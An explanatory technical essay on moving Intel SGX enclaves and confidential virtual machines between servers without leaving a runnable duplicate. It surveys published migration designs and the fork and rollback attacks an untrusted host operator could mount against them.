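# Moving an enclave or confidential virtual machine without leaving a duplicate

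## What it means to move a sealed program, and why a copy is hard to rule out

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that let a program run on a machine whose owner can neither read the program's memory nor alter it undetected. Intel and AMD build these features into server chips, mostly for cloud customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud provider. Programs sometimes have to move because machines need repairs and upgrades. Moving a program means copying it to another machine and then disabling the original. For most software, a failure to disable the original hardly matters.

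For some programs, a leftover copy matters a great deal. Suppose a rule limits a digital mind (a program whose running might count as a mind, such as an emulated brain or a sentient AI) to one running instance. Its server must shut down for repair, so the mind has to move to another. The company that operates both servers would gain from putting a second mind to work, and whoever enforces the rule does not trust the company. Yet the company carries out the whole move, using its own software and network. Can the chips ensure that only one mind exists afterwards, whatever the company does? More ordinary programs raise the same question. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator who can set a sealed payment program back to an earlier balance can spend the same coins again.

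### What the hardware provides

An enclave is a protected region inside a single process. Neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer among several virtual machines) can read its memory. Intel's version is Software Guard Extensions, or SGX. A confidential virtual machine has the same protection around a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is TDX, which calls the protected machine a trust domain, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a small separate processor on AMD's chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine, and that the hypervisor never gets the key. Much of the research on moving sealed programs concerns enclaves, but Intel is phasing out SGX. According to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, a Tom's Hardware news report of October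 2026, the Diamond Rapids server chips will be the last to include it, though Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s.

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the protection to hold. For an SGX enclave, it consists of the processor and the code inside the enclave. For a trust domain, it also includes an Intel-signed software module that sits between the hypervisor and the protected machine. For SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) trusts the chip, its security processor and the virtual machine itself, and assumes that everything else, including the BIOS and device drivers, is malicious and possibly coordinated. The host is the untrusted side, which consists of the hypervisor, the machine's own operating system and the people who operate the machine.

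Before anyone sends secrets to a sealed program, they need to know that it is the right program, and attestation gives them a signed report from the hardware to check. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, by Anati, Gueron and colleagues, describes how this works in SGX. As the host loads an enclave, the processor computes a hash over the contents of its pages, their order and their security settings. A special enclave from Intel then signs a report containing that hash, and a remote party checks the signature before handing over any data. The report shows what code is running and on what kind of platform, but not how many copies are running. Intel's original signature scheme also had an anonymous mode in which the remote party could not tell which machine had signed.

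An enclave's memory is lost when the application closes or crashes, or when the machine shuts down or hibernates, so the faulty server in the example cannot be switched off for a day and come back with its enclaves intact. To keep any data, an enclave has to seal it, which means encrypting it and storing the result on an ordinary disk. The processor derives the sealing key from a secret unique to that chip, combined with the identity of the enclave or of its developer. The same enclave can obtain the key again after a restart, but only on the same machine. If the repair shop scraps the processor, the sealed state becomes permanently unreadable.

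Sealing also doesn't show whether data is current. The host controls the disk and can return last week's file, which decrypts as well as today's. The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, which software can raise but never lower. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018) describes how an enclave raises a hardware counter, adds the new value to the data and seals both. On restart, the enclave compares the stored value with the counter and rejects the file if they differ. SGX allowed each enclave up to 256 such counters. Like the sealing key, these counters belong to one machine, and Briongos and colleagues report that SGX programs in the cloud have no hardware counters.

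### How an ordinary virtual machine moves

Operators have moved ordinary virtual machines between computers for two decades, usually without users noticing. Clark, Fraser and colleagues built a typical method for the Xen hypervisor, described in *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (2005). The computer the program leaves is the source, and the one it moves to is the destination.

In the first round, the source sends all of the program's memory while the program keeps running. Each later round resends the pages that changed during the previous one. When further rounds would do little to reduce the number of pages left to send, the source pauses the program and sends the remaining pages together with the contents of the processor's registers. The destination then resumes the program where it stopped.

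The arithmetic follows from the rule that each round sends what changed during the one before. Let M be the size of the memory, d the rate at which the program changes it and b the bandwidth of the network. The first round takes M/b seconds, and in that time the program changes d × M/b of data, or M(d/b). Sending this takes M(d/b)/b seconds, during which M(d/b)^2 changes. After n rounds the data left to send is

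M(d/b)^n

and the pause lasts as long as it takes to send that remainder. For a program with 1 TB of memory, a network of 100 Gb/s and d/b = 0.25, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Data sent | Time | Changed in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 80 s | 250 GB |
| 2 | 250 GB | 20 s | 62.5 GB |
| 3 | 62.5 GB | 5 s | 15.6 GB |
| Pause | 15.6 GB | 1.25 s | nothing |

The whole move takes about 106 seconds, and the program stops for 1.25 of them. Pausing it first and then copying everything would have stopped it for 80 seconds.

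Real programs don't follow the formula exactly. When Clark and colleagues moved a busy web server, the first three rounds sent 676.8, 126.7 and 39.0 MB, so the ratio was 0.19 at one step and 0.31 at the next. They paused the server with 18.2 MB left to send, and users couldn't reach it for 210 milliseconds. Most programs also have a small set of pages that change as fast as the network can send them. Extra rounds don't shrink this set, so the pause has a minimum length. If the whole program behaves like that (d ≥ b), the remainder never shrinks. A test program that wrote constantly to half the memory of a 512 MB virtual machine had to stop for 3.5 seconds.

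For a sealed program, the end of the pause matters most, because both machines then hold a complete, suspended copy. This is the handover, when the right to run passes from source to destination. In Clark and colleagues' protocol, the source's copy counts as the real one until the destination confirms receiving everything. After that, the source "may now discard the original VM". Their safety rule is that at least one machine has a consistent copy at all times. They had no rule against two and did not need one, because the hypervisor was trusted and a spare copy did no harm. Cloud operators clone ordinary virtual machines on purpose, for instance to run more web servers when traffic rises, as Gu, Hua and colleagues note in *Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud*, but cloning an enclave may be an attack.

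With confidential computing, the host can no longer read the memory it is supposed to send, so a component inside the trusted computing base has to encrypt the pages for a destination it has checked and then export them. The host still carries the encrypted pages and can keep a copy.

### Encryption does not prevent copying

Encryption keeps the host from reading a memory image but doesn't stop it from copying the encrypted data. The host can make as many copies as its storage allows, and each is as good as the original.

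Cryptographers met the same obstacle with one-time programs, which a user should be able to run only once, on a single input. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) recounts how Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed the idea in 2008 and explains that software alone cannot deliver it, because the user can copy the program before running it and use a fresh copy for each new input. The 2008 construction needed a one-time memory, a piece of hardware with a changeable internal state. The difficulty is general, since classical information "can always be copied" (*Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, 2024). Although quantum information cannot be cloned, Broadbent and Gutoski proved in *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) that it does not yield general one-time programs without such hardware either. The two 2024 papers look for exceptions among randomised programs, but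 neither would help with an ordinary server, whose memory is classical.

If there is to be only one runnable instance (a copy of the program together with everything needed to start or continue it), its uniqueness has to come from something the host cannot copy along with the bits. If only one sealed component holds the key to an image, stored copies of that image cannot run anywhere else, and deleting the key makes them all useless. A counter in the chip can rule out old saved states, because their numbers no longer match it. Or the program may need permission to run from a trusted module or an outside party that gives it to one machine at a time. Like the one-time memory, each of these relies on a piece of state that changes once and that the host cannot set back. Because a key is also just a string of bits, it helps only as long as the component holding it never releases it twice.

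SGX stops the host from copying a running enclave's encrypted pages into another enclave, but it doesn't stop the host from starting the same program several times on one machine. Briongos and colleagues explain that only the machine's resources limit the number of instances, and that all of them have the same identity and obtain the same sealing key. SGX also offers no way to tell them apart. Of the 72 SGX applications the researchers examined, 14 were open to attacks that run several instances of the same enclave.

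Three of the 14 used monotonic counters. Counters protect against rollback, where the host restarts a program from an older state as if it were the newest. They do less against a fork, where two instances continue from the same state, because both can read the same counter and pass the check. The group's earlier paper, *No Forking Way* (2023), examines BI-SGX, an application that seals data into a database and computes on it later. A proposed fix used counter values as indexes so that no two items could share one, but an attacker could still give several items the same index by running two instances of the enclave.

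The same researchers built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave check for another running copy of itself. The enclave repeatedly fills part of the processor's cache and measures whether something else keeps pushing its data out, as another copy would. Their classifier scored up to 0.99 on the F1 measure (1 is perfect), even with a program in the background that used the cache heavily. Enclaves need this workaround because the hardware itself offers little help. The method works only within one machine, because an instance on the source and one on the destination share no cache.

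### Three demands in "move, not copy"

The phrase "move, not copy" runs together three demands, and a design can meet one of them while failing another.

- At most one instance runs at any moment, including the moments around the handover.
- At least one instance survives, so that some machine can always continue the program.
- Nothing left behind can be revived: no suspended memory, sealed file or recording of the network traffic is enough to start the program again.

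Clark and colleagues' protocol ensures that the program survives but does little to prevent a duplicate. Nothing runs during the pause, but the host holds two complete copies and could start both. The opposite mistake is to erase the source before the destination has confirmed that it has everything. This prevents a duplicate, but a network failure at the wrong moment destroys the program. Gu and colleagues' list of security properties for enclave migration includes "single instance", meaning that a migration may restore only one enclave, but it does not include survival.

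Requiring that no revivable copy be left behind is different from requiring that at most one instance runs, although a host with such a leftover can usually break that limit later. In the case of the digital mind, an inspector who counted running minds on the day of the move would find one and miss the leftover. If an outside party gives permission to run to only one machine at a time, the source could keep a complete old copy without breaking the limit, since the copy cannot start while the destination has the permission. The old copy might even be useful if the destination later breaks down, but reviving it would be a rollback, and the mind would lose everything that had happened to it since the move. Whether such a leftover is a safeguard or a breach depends on what the rule was meant to protect.

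The demand that the program survive a failed move conflicts with both of the other demands. The surest way to meet it is to keep a spare until the new copy is known to work, but the host should not have a spare.

### What the host can do

According to Asad and colleagues, a hostile hypervisor can pause, resume, snapshot and migrate a confidential virtual machine at will. The host also controls the power, the disks and the network, so it can record, delay or drop any message between source and destination, give old files to a restarted program, and cut the power at any moment. If the hardware works as intended, the host cannot read the sealed memory, change it unnoticed or obtain the keys.

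The host can always stop the program. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can terminate a protected machine at any time without the machine's permission. Intel's white paper on TDX states that protecting a trust domain against denial of service by the hypervisor is "not a security objective". Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* leaves such attacks out of the Linux kernel's threat model for both products because the host keeps full control of processor time, memory and bandwidth.

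So the three demands cannot all hold against the same opponent. A design can try to enforce the limit of one running instance and the ban on revivable leftovers against an operator who actively tries to break them. It can protect the program's survival only against accidents, and only when the operator wants the program to survive. The operator in the example does want the mind to survive, but would prefer two copies of it. It can also stage an accident by cutting a cable halfway through the handover and then asking for the source to be allowed to resume. The sealed program cannot distinguish a staged failure from a real one, so any rule for recovering from failures has to be safe even when someone causes them deliberately.

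Protection is weaker against physical attacks on a running chip or its memory. Asad and colleagues describe an odd feature of the threat model, which treats a cloud company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor but relies on the same company, as the owner of the building, not to tamper with the circuits. When researchers reported one such attack, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announced no countermeasure, because the attack fell outside the published threat model. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a small, cheap circuit board on the memory bus can make protected machines from both vendors read stale data, and can forge attestation on TDX. Software alone has sometimes been enough. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor could read SEV-SNP guests and forge their attestation reports. Forged attestation is especially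 bad for a move, because the source would encrypt the mind for a destination that only appeared to be sealed, and the operator could decrypt it and start any number of copies.

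## Moving a running SGX enclave: the original destroys itself

Intel never gave SGX a way to move a running enclave to another machine, so researchers built one in software. Gu and colleagues published the first working design in 2017. In it, an enclave makes an encrypted copy of itself, gives the key to one new enclave on another machine, and then stops for good. Later designs changed how the enclave stops and who holds the key, but kept most of this plan.

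### Why the host cannot move an enclave by itself

The host's one way to get an enclave's pages out of protected memory is to swap them to ordinary memory, which SGX allows because protected memory is limited. The processor encrypts each page, adds an authentication code and records a version number, so the host can't later return an altered or outdated page. An operating system could swap out a whole enclave and save the result as a file, but no other machine could decrypt it, because the encryption key is unique to the processor and never leaves it.

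An enclave cannot directly read all of its own state. When an interrupt stops a thread inside an enclave, the processor saves the thread's registers in a slot in the enclave's memory and adds one to a counter called CSSA (current state save area). When the thread resumes, the processor restores the registers and subtracts one. If the host runs the enclave's exception handler first and another interrupt arrives, the processor fills the next slot and the counter rises to 2. The counter determines which slot the processor restores from, and so where the thread continues. No software can read the counter directly or set it, and an attacker who got a false value accepted could hijack the program.

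*Toward Live Migration of SGX-Enabled Virtual Machines* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2016) proposed changing the processor. Each machine would have a migration enclave. The two enclaves would attest each other and agree on a secret, which a new instruction would load into the processor's memory encryption unit. The hypervisors could then use other new instructions to export and import enclave pages. The researchers also considered a software library, but decided against it because enclaves built without the library could not move.

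*eMotion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2019) specified the instructions and tested them in an emulator. Exporting a sample enclave of 616 pages (about 2.5 MB) took 6.7 milliseconds, and importing it took 4.3. The design protects pages in transit but leaves the detection of forks and rollbacks to separate tools, so it would not have guaranteed that a move left no duplicate. Intel had patented similar instructions. None of this reached a product, and *ConstMig* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2023; revised January 2026) still lists SGX as having no hardware support for migration.

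### Freezing the enclave from inside

Gu and colleagues chose the library. Their development kit adds a control thread to every enclave, which becomes active only when the host signals a move. Because the thread runs inside the enclave, it can read the enclave's memory. It computes a hash of the memory, encrypts both with a random migration key and writes the encrypted copy to ordinary memory. The hypervisor then sends that copy to the destination with the rest of the virtual machine.

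The copy is consistent only if nothing changes while the control thread is making it. The control thread can't suspend the enclave's other threads itself, so it would normally ask the operating system to do it. Gu and colleagues show how a hostile operating system could exploit this. Suppose a thread is transferring 5,000 from account A to account B, and the two balances should always add up to 5,000. The operating system reports that it has stopped the thread but lets it run. The control thread reads A before the withdrawal and B after the deposit, and finds 5,000 in each. The balances in the restored enclave then add up to 10,000, even though nobody broke the encryption or altered the copy.

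To avoid relying on the operating system, the design uses two-phase checkpointing. In the first phase, the control thread sets a flag in the enclave's memory. Every worker thread checks the flag when it enters the enclave and, if it is set, spins in a loop that changes nothing. A thread in the middle of a long calculation won't enter again for some time, but interrupts stop it regularly, and the enclave's exception handler also checks the flag. Each thread is marked as free, busy or spinning. The control thread waits until no thread is busy, then starts the second phase, in which it copies the memory. The operating system can delay the copy indefinitely by keeping a thread busy, but it can't make the copy inconsistent.

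The same bookkeeping also gives the value of the hidden counter. The processor returns this value each time a thread enters the enclave, and the entry code records it. The counter must be 0 for a free thread and one higher than the recorded value for a spinning thread, because an interrupt has taken the spinning thread out of the enclave by the time the virtual machine moves. Software on the destination can't set the counter directly, so it enters the new enclave and triggers interrupts until the counter is right. That software is untrusted, so the new enclave's control thread checks the counter before the program resumes.

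### The key goes to one destination

Gu and colleagues set six security properties for a migration:

- State confidentiality: the enclave's state does not leak during the move.
- State integrity: nobody can tamper with it.
- State consistency: the memory and the thread states in the checkpoint fit together.
- State continuity: the move cannot set the enclave back to an earlier state.
- Single instance: the move restores only one enclave.
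- Minimal trusted computing base: the move relies on no software except the code inside the enclave.

Their example of why a single instance matters is a mail server in an enclave. A client issues three commands, which create a draft addressed to Alice, Bob and Eve, delete Eve from it, and send it. The operator migrates the enclave after the first command but keeps the source running. The source deletes Eve and confirms the deletion. The operator then passes the "send" command to the destination, where the draft still lists Eve, so she gets the mail. Both copies work correctly, and the client cannot tell that there are two.

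"Single instance" refers to the enclave's state, since a host can start the same program any number of times. A move begins with the destination host starting a new enclave from that program, without any secrets in it. The source enclave's control thread attests the new enclave, as the owner did when the program first started, so the owner doesn't have to take part in every move. The two enclaves then set up an encrypted channel, and the source proves its identity with a private key. The program file contains this key only in encrypted form, but the owner gave it to the original enclave in readable form. The source sets up only one channel, no matter how many enclaves request one.

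The handover follows a fixed order:

1. The worker threads stop, and the control thread encrypts the checkpoint.
2. The host transfers all the data to the destination.
3. The source sends the migration key through the encrypted channel.
4. The source leaves its stop flag set, so its worker threads spin forever.

If someone cancels the move before the third step, the source deletes the key and the checkpoint becomes useless. Gu and colleagues call the last step "self-destroy". In this step the source erases nothing and only has to leave its threads spinning, as they have been since before the copy was made. The source therefore does no further work between sending the key and destroying itself, and the two copies never run at the same time.

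Because the original destroys itself, the program can be lost. If the destination crashes after the source has sent the key, or the host drops the message containing the key, the source stays frozen and the program runs nowhere. Gu and colleagues describe no confirmation from the destination, and a replacement enclave could not get the key because the source opens only one channel. Everything in the enclave's memory is then lost, except data the program had already sealed to disk. Sending the key last shortens the period of risk, because the source can still cancel if the network fails during the long data transfer.

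A speed-up in the same paper weakens this protection. To keep attestation, which takes at least two network round trips, from delaying the move, the source can give the key in advance to an "agent enclave" on the destination, which passes it on once the virtual machine arrives. If someone then cancels the move, deleting the source's copy of the key no longer makes the checkpoint useless, because the agent also has a copy. Gu and colleagues consider this variant equally secure but don't explain how the agent would learn of a cancellation when the host controls the network.

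The design handles backups separately, since restoring a legitimate backup is technically the same as a rollback attack. The enclave encrypts a backup with a key from its owner and must request that key again to restore the backup. The owner can then check the log of these requests for suspicious ones.

The tests ran on two laptops. Moving a virtual machine with 64 enclaves took 4.7% longer than moving one that ran the same applications without enclaves, and the virtual machine's pause was 3 milliseconds longer. However, the programs were small. In the test that timed the checkpoints, each checkpoint was 20 KB and took roughly 255 microseconds, including about 200 for encryption. Programs inside the enclaves may also pause for much longer than the virtual machine does, because in the paper's sequence of steps the hypervisor continues the migration only after every enclave has frozen.

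### The stop flag and the restart

Alder and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Gu's group had not said whether the stop flag survives a restart. If the flag exists only in the enclave's memory, the host can erase it by ending the process.

The attack starts before the migration, when the operator tells the enclave that it is about to shut down. The enclave raises its monotonic counter to 1 and seals its state with that number. The operator restarts the enclave from this file and then migrates it. The destination takes over, and the source freezes. The operator then kills the frozen process and starts the program again on the source machine with the sealed file. The new process has no stop flag, and the number in the file matches the machine's counter, which the migration did not change. The enclave therefore accepts the file and continues running on the source while the migrated copy runs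 on the destination.

The restarted copy runs from an older saved state, because the frozen memory was lost when the process ended. An enclave that never seals anything would restart empty, so the attack works only on programs that save their state. Most serious programs do this, and an operator would want a digital mind to do it too.

The enclave could instead save the flag permanently and check it at every start. That stops the attack but prevents the enclave from returning to the machine, because a legitimate return looks the same as a fork. In the faulty server example, the mind could move away for the repair but never move back. A cloud operator that regularly empties machines for maintenance would run out of places to put the program. Alder and colleagues solve this by moving the enclave's sealing key and counters with it and deleting the old counters.

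However, counters alone don't stop every fork. Briongos and colleagues conclude that a complete defence needs a trusted third party, which can be a single server or a distributed system.

### Stopping an enclave at an arbitrary point

*CTR* (Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues, 2022), short for checkpoint, transfer and restore, gives part of the job to such a third party and needs no new hardware. Gu's method moves a whole virtual machine and has to wait for the threads to reach a safe place, whereas CTR moves a single process and works with CRIU, a standard Linux tool that may stop a process at any moment.

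To freeze the enclave, the host sends a signal to each of its threads. The processor saves the thread's registers inside the enclave and jumps to code outside. Normally the thread would go straight back in, but CTR keeps it in a loop outside. One migration thread then enters the enclave, encrypts the data, heap, stack and saved registers, and writes them to a buffer that CRIU can copy. The migration thread can also overwrite the saved positions of the other threads, so that the enclave crashes if the host resumes one of them where it was interrupted. That doesn't help against a thread the host never interrupted, as in the bank transfer. To detect such a thread, the enclave would have to track its own threads, as in Gu's design. Nakatsuka and colleagues suggest using this tracking, but only to work out the hidden counter.

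On the destination, CTR creates a placeholder thread for each thread it stopped on the source. Interrupting the placeholders makes the processor raise the hidden counters to the right values. The new enclave then overwrites its own memory with the old enclave's state, and the threads continue where the originals stopped.

CRIU finishes saving a process before it starts restoring it, so the source and destination might never run at the same time. The source therefore leaves its key with a trusted "migration key service", which could be an enclave on another machine. The service attests both sides and releases the key to only one destination. Before the encrypted state leaves the enclave, CTR also blocks the source from resuming.

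From then on, the program exists only as a file and a key. The advantage over Gu's order is that another destination can replace one that breaks down before collecting the key. This order also lets a program leave memory while its machine restarts for a firmware update, then return to the same machine. But if the key service loses the key, or the destination crashes just after receiving it, the program is lost.

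CTR lets developers set their own rules for migration. They write a function that runs on the destination after the enclave has restored its state but before the program resumes. The function can inspect the whole state and decide whether the program may continue. Nakatsuka and colleagues give two examples:

- A limit on the number of moves, for developers who worry that each one might leak a little information. A counter in the enclave's memory goes down by one with every restoration, and at zero the program may not resume.
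- Clearing data that made sense only on the old machine, such as a cache of local sessions.

The limit on moves could be dangerous for a program that has to survive. The check happens on the destination, after the source can no longer resume, so exceeding the limit would end the program instead of leaving it on the source. The counter is also part of the saved state, so restoring an older state would restore the older count. The limit therefore depends on the key service never releasing a key twice.

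Developers can also let the host resume the source enclave after the copy. Nakatsuka and colleagues acknowledge that this is a fork and say it "may be desirable in some circumstances". Anyone enforcing a one-copy rule would have to examine the enclave's code and accept only versions without this option, a check that attestation makes possible.

Saving a 1 GB enclave took 0.95 seconds and restoring it took 2.55 seconds, including 1.91 seconds to create the new enclave. Both times grew in proportion to the enclave's size. In another test, the throughput of a small bank database in a 64 MB enclave fell from about 1,300 transactions per second to 750 during the move and recovered after 1.4 seconds. Both tests ran on one cloud machine, with the saved files in its memory, so the figures include no network transfer. Sending 1 GB over a 10 Gb/s link would add about 0.8 seconds.

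### Larger enclaves and longer risks

Intel has restricted SGX to server processors and, according to Kumar and colleagues, plans to support it there up to the Diamond Rapids generation. Both Intel and AMD have built migration into their confidential virtual machines, so these enclave designs are now mainly of historical interest. Research on moving enclaves has continued, however. In *Unified Enclave Abstraction and Secure Enclave Migration on Heterogeneous TEE Architectures*, Gu, Li and colleagues use the control thread from Gu's earlier work to move enclaves between Intel, AMD and ARM processors. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) presents TALOS, a system that moves an application's stored data as well as its running state.

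Most of the other work has dealt with enclave size. Early SGX chips had about 92 MB of usable enclave memory, while recent ones support up to 512 GB. *MigSGX* (Nakashima and Kourai, 2021) saves and restores an enclave's memory in a pipeline instead of preparing one large copy, which made migration up to 52% faster. The program still has to stop for the whole transfer. When Kumar and colleagues measured this kind of migration over a 1 Gb/s network, a 1 GB enclave took about 8 seconds and a 20 GB enclave took about 160 seconds.

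ConstMig starts the program on the destination almost at once and fetches the rest of its memory later, which cut the pause by 77 to 96% compared with MigSGX. It also reverses Gu's order by sending the key first and most of the data afterwards. The source begins to release the program's main memory only after the destination confirms that it has the key. If no confirmation arrives, the source resumes, which is safe because the destination has almost nothing to decrypt with the key.

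Once the confirmation arrives, the source can never resume, and the program's memory is split between two machines until the last page arrives. If either machine crashes before then, the program is lost. This risk lasts for most of the transfer, which is well over two minutes for a 20 GB enclave on the same network, whereas in Gu's design it begins only after all the data has arrived.

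## Moving an SGX enclave's sealed data and counters

Gu's method moves an enclave's memory but not its sealing key or counters, because both are tied to the source machine. Alder and colleagues designed their 2018 system to move the key and counters.

The system moves what an enclave has stored, not its running memory. An enclave loses its memory at every shutdown, so the group assumes that a well-designed one can save everything important at short notice. To move, the enclave saves its state, stops, and starts again on the destination. An enclave that can't do this would also need a method like Gu's, which copies the memory from inside the enclave. The group couldn't combine the two systems, partly because Gu's code was not public.

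### Two attacks on a payment channel

Alder and colleagues describe two attacks that would become possible if the enclaves of Teechan, a cryptocurrency payment system, could be moved without their counters. In Teechan, two enclaves set up a channel, and then either can pay the other with a single message. Each enclave saves its encrypted state to disk with a version number from a hardware counter. In the examples below, the counter values follow the paper and the balances are invented.

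The fork attack restarts the source enclave, which clears Gu's stop flag. Suppose Alice's enclave seals a balance of 100 coins as version 1 and then moves. On the destination, she pays Bob 60 coins. The operator then restarts the source enclave from the old file, which the enclave accepts because the source's counter still reads 1. The destination enclave now holds 40 coins and the source enclave holds 100, including the 60 that already belong to Bob.

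The rollback attack needs only one running enclave, but the destination must be able to read files from the source. A system that moved the sealing key without the counters would therefore prevent data loss but make this attack possible.

| Step | What happens | Counter in use | File the enclave saves or loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The enclave saves its state on the source | Source: 1 | Version 1, 100 coins |
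| 2 | Alice pays Bob 20 coins three times | Source: 4 | Versions 2, 3 and 4, the last with 40 coins |
| 3 | The enclave moves with a balance of 40 | None yet on the destination | None |
| 4 | The operator announces a shutdown | Destination: 1 | A new version 1, 40 coins |
| 5 | The operator restarts the enclave with the file from step 1 | Destination: 1 | The old version 1, 100 coins |

The enclave accepts the old file in step 5 because the file's version number matches the new counter. Alder and colleagues note that an operator who can repeat the attack can achieve the same result as a fork.

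### Requirements that compare before and after

The group set four security requirements:

- **R1, SGX guarantees:** a movable enclave keeps all the protection that SGX gives an equivalent enclave that cannot move.
- **R2, controlled migration:** an enclave moves only with the machine owner's authorisation, and only to the correct destination.
- **R3, fork prevention:** any fork of a movable enclave's stored state must also be possible against the equivalent enclave that cannot move.
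- **R4, rollback prevention:** the same holds for any rollback of the stored state.

R3 and R4 guarantee only that migration adds no new attack. An enclave that was already open to forks on one machine may remain so. That guarantee is sensible for a developer who wants to move a program without weakening it, but a rule that allows only one running copy of a digital mind requires that there be no forks at all.

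The party that R2 protects also differs from the party that needs protection in the digital mind example. R2 stops an outsider from moving the enclave to a machine the outsider chooses. In the example, the company that operates the mind owns both machines, so it can authorise any move between them. Whoever enforces the rule would have to rely on the code that carries out the move.

### The Migration Enclave and the Migration Library

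That code has two parts. The first is the Migration Enclave. Each machine has one, running in a management virtual machine that never moves. During setup, the cloud provider gives the Migration Enclave a key or certificate so that it can recognise the provider's other machines. The second part is the Migration Library, which the developer builds into each movable enclave. It replaces Intel's functions for sealing and counters with versions that allow the sealed data and counters to be moved.

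A move goes as follows:

1. The application tells its enclave that it will move. The library stops the enclave's normal work and deletes its counters on the source.
2. The library attests the Migration Enclave on the same machine and sends it the sealing key, the counter values and the destination's address.
3. The Migration Enclaves on the two machines attest each other, check that they run identical code and belong to the same provider, and set up an encrypted channel.
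4. The source's Migration Enclave sends the data. The one on the destination passes it to an enclave with exactly the same code as the original, or holds it until such an enclave starts.
5. The new enclave's library installs the data and returns a confirmation, after which the source deletes its copy.

Alder and colleagues let data centre operators customise the Migration Enclave, for instance by adding their own certificates. A customised version that sent the data twice would create two enclaves, so an inspector would have to check which versions the library accepts.

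The library generates a random 128-bit key once and encrypts the enclave's files with it on every machine where the enclave runs. It seals this portable key with the processor's own sealing key and stores the result on disk. During a move, only the portable key has to go through the protected channel, and the host can copy the encrypted files unchanged. Developers can still use Intel's original sealing for data that should never leave a machine.

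Counters can't move, because they are part of the machine. The destination could create a new counter and raise it step by step to the old value, but the hardware limits how often software can do this. The library instead stores an offset and adds it to the hardware counter:

effective value = hardware counter + offset

Suppose the enclave has raised its counter to 57 on machine A. It moves to B, saves its state 20 times and moves on to C.

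| Moment | Hardware counter | Offset | Effective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A, before the move | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| On B, just after arrival | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| On B, after 20 saves | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| On C, just after arrival | 0 | 77 | 77 |

A file with version 57 opens on B immediately after the first move. After one more save, the counter's effective value is 58, so B rejects version 57. Moving the counter takes the same work whether it stood at 57 or at 5 million.

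Excluding Intel's libraries, the Migration Enclave has 217 lines of code and the library has 940, so both are short enough to audit. Incrementing a counter took 12.3% longer than with Intel's function, the largest overhead of any counter operation, while reading one took no measurable extra time. Sealing was slightly faster because the library already had its key in memory. Across 1,000 migrations, moving the enclave added an average of 0.47 seconds to the virtual machine's migration time.

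### Why the source deletes its counters first

The offset is in a file on the host's disk, and the host can replace that file with an older copy. Deleting the source's counters makes older copies useless there, because they refer to counters that no longer exist and the enclave gets an error whatever the offset is. Nobody can create a new counter with the same identifier and a lower value, because SGX includes a random number in each identifier.

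The library sends the migration data to the Migration Enclave only after the hardware confirms that it has deleted the counters. If the library sent the data first, the host could end the process before the deletion and restart the enclave on the source, where the newest file would still match the counter, while the destination installed the data. Deleting the counters first makes the source's files unusable before any other machine can use the state.

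This also lets an enclave return to a machine it has left, which a permanent stop flag would prevent. The return is a new migration with new counters, and the files from the enclave's earlier time on that machine remain useless.

The key left on the source remains usable, however. The library's file on disk contains the portable key and a flag that records whether the enclave has moved. If the flag is set, the library does not start. No counter protects this file, so the host can keep a copy from before the move and load it afterwards. Alder and colleagues acknowledge that the library might not detect an outdated file, and they rely on the missing counters to cause an error.

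This leaves two ways to keep a duplicate, although the paper doesn't discuss either in those terms. An enclave that seals data without using counters gets no error, so the host can start it again on the source. The host could also start two instances of the enclave on the source before the move. Both would load the newest file and pass the counter check. When one moved, its library would stop that instance and delete the counters, but the other would keep running until it next needed a counter. R3 permits both cases, because the host could already fork such enclaves on a single machine.

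An inspector could close the first gap by accepting only enclaves that check a counter at every start and stop if the counter is missing. Closing the second gap requires a limit on how many instances can run. Briongos and colleagues found one SGX application, Proof of Luck, that uses counters to enforce such a limit. It reserves every counter on the machine when it starts, which prevents a second instance from starting but also prevents other programs on that machine from using counters.

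### When the confirmation is lost

The protocol has a rule for failed moves. If an error occurs, the migration data stays in the source's Migration Enclave until someone resolves the error or selects another destination. This rescues the enclave if the first destination breaks down before it installs the data. Alder and colleagues don't discuss what happens if the destination installs the data and only the confirmation goes missing. Their protocol, as published, appears to allow a duplicate:

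1. The source deletes its counter, which stood at 57, and its Migration Enclave sends the value and the portable key to machine B.
2. The enclave on B creates a counter at 0, sets the offset to 57 and starts running.
3. B sends its confirmation, but the host drops the message.
4. The operator reports that B has failed and selects machine C.
5. The source still has the data and sends it to C, where a second enclave creates its own counter at 0, sets the offset to 57 and starts running.

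Both enclaves have the same key, open the same files and calculate the same effective value. Each then counts on its own hardware, so when B saves version 58 and C saves a different version 58, neither gets an error. Deleting the source's counters doesn't help, because neither copy uses them.

The operator can cause this failure on purpose. The paper assumes an attacker who can manipulate all network traffic. It leaves denial of service out of scope, but here the attacker drops a message to get a second copy, not to stop the program. The paper's argument against forks is that the Migration Enclave sends the data to only one destination machine. But the recovery rule allows another destination after an error, and the paper describes no check that the first machine never installed the data. The prototype's public code might contain such a check. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software,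 lists the code's last update as February 2020.

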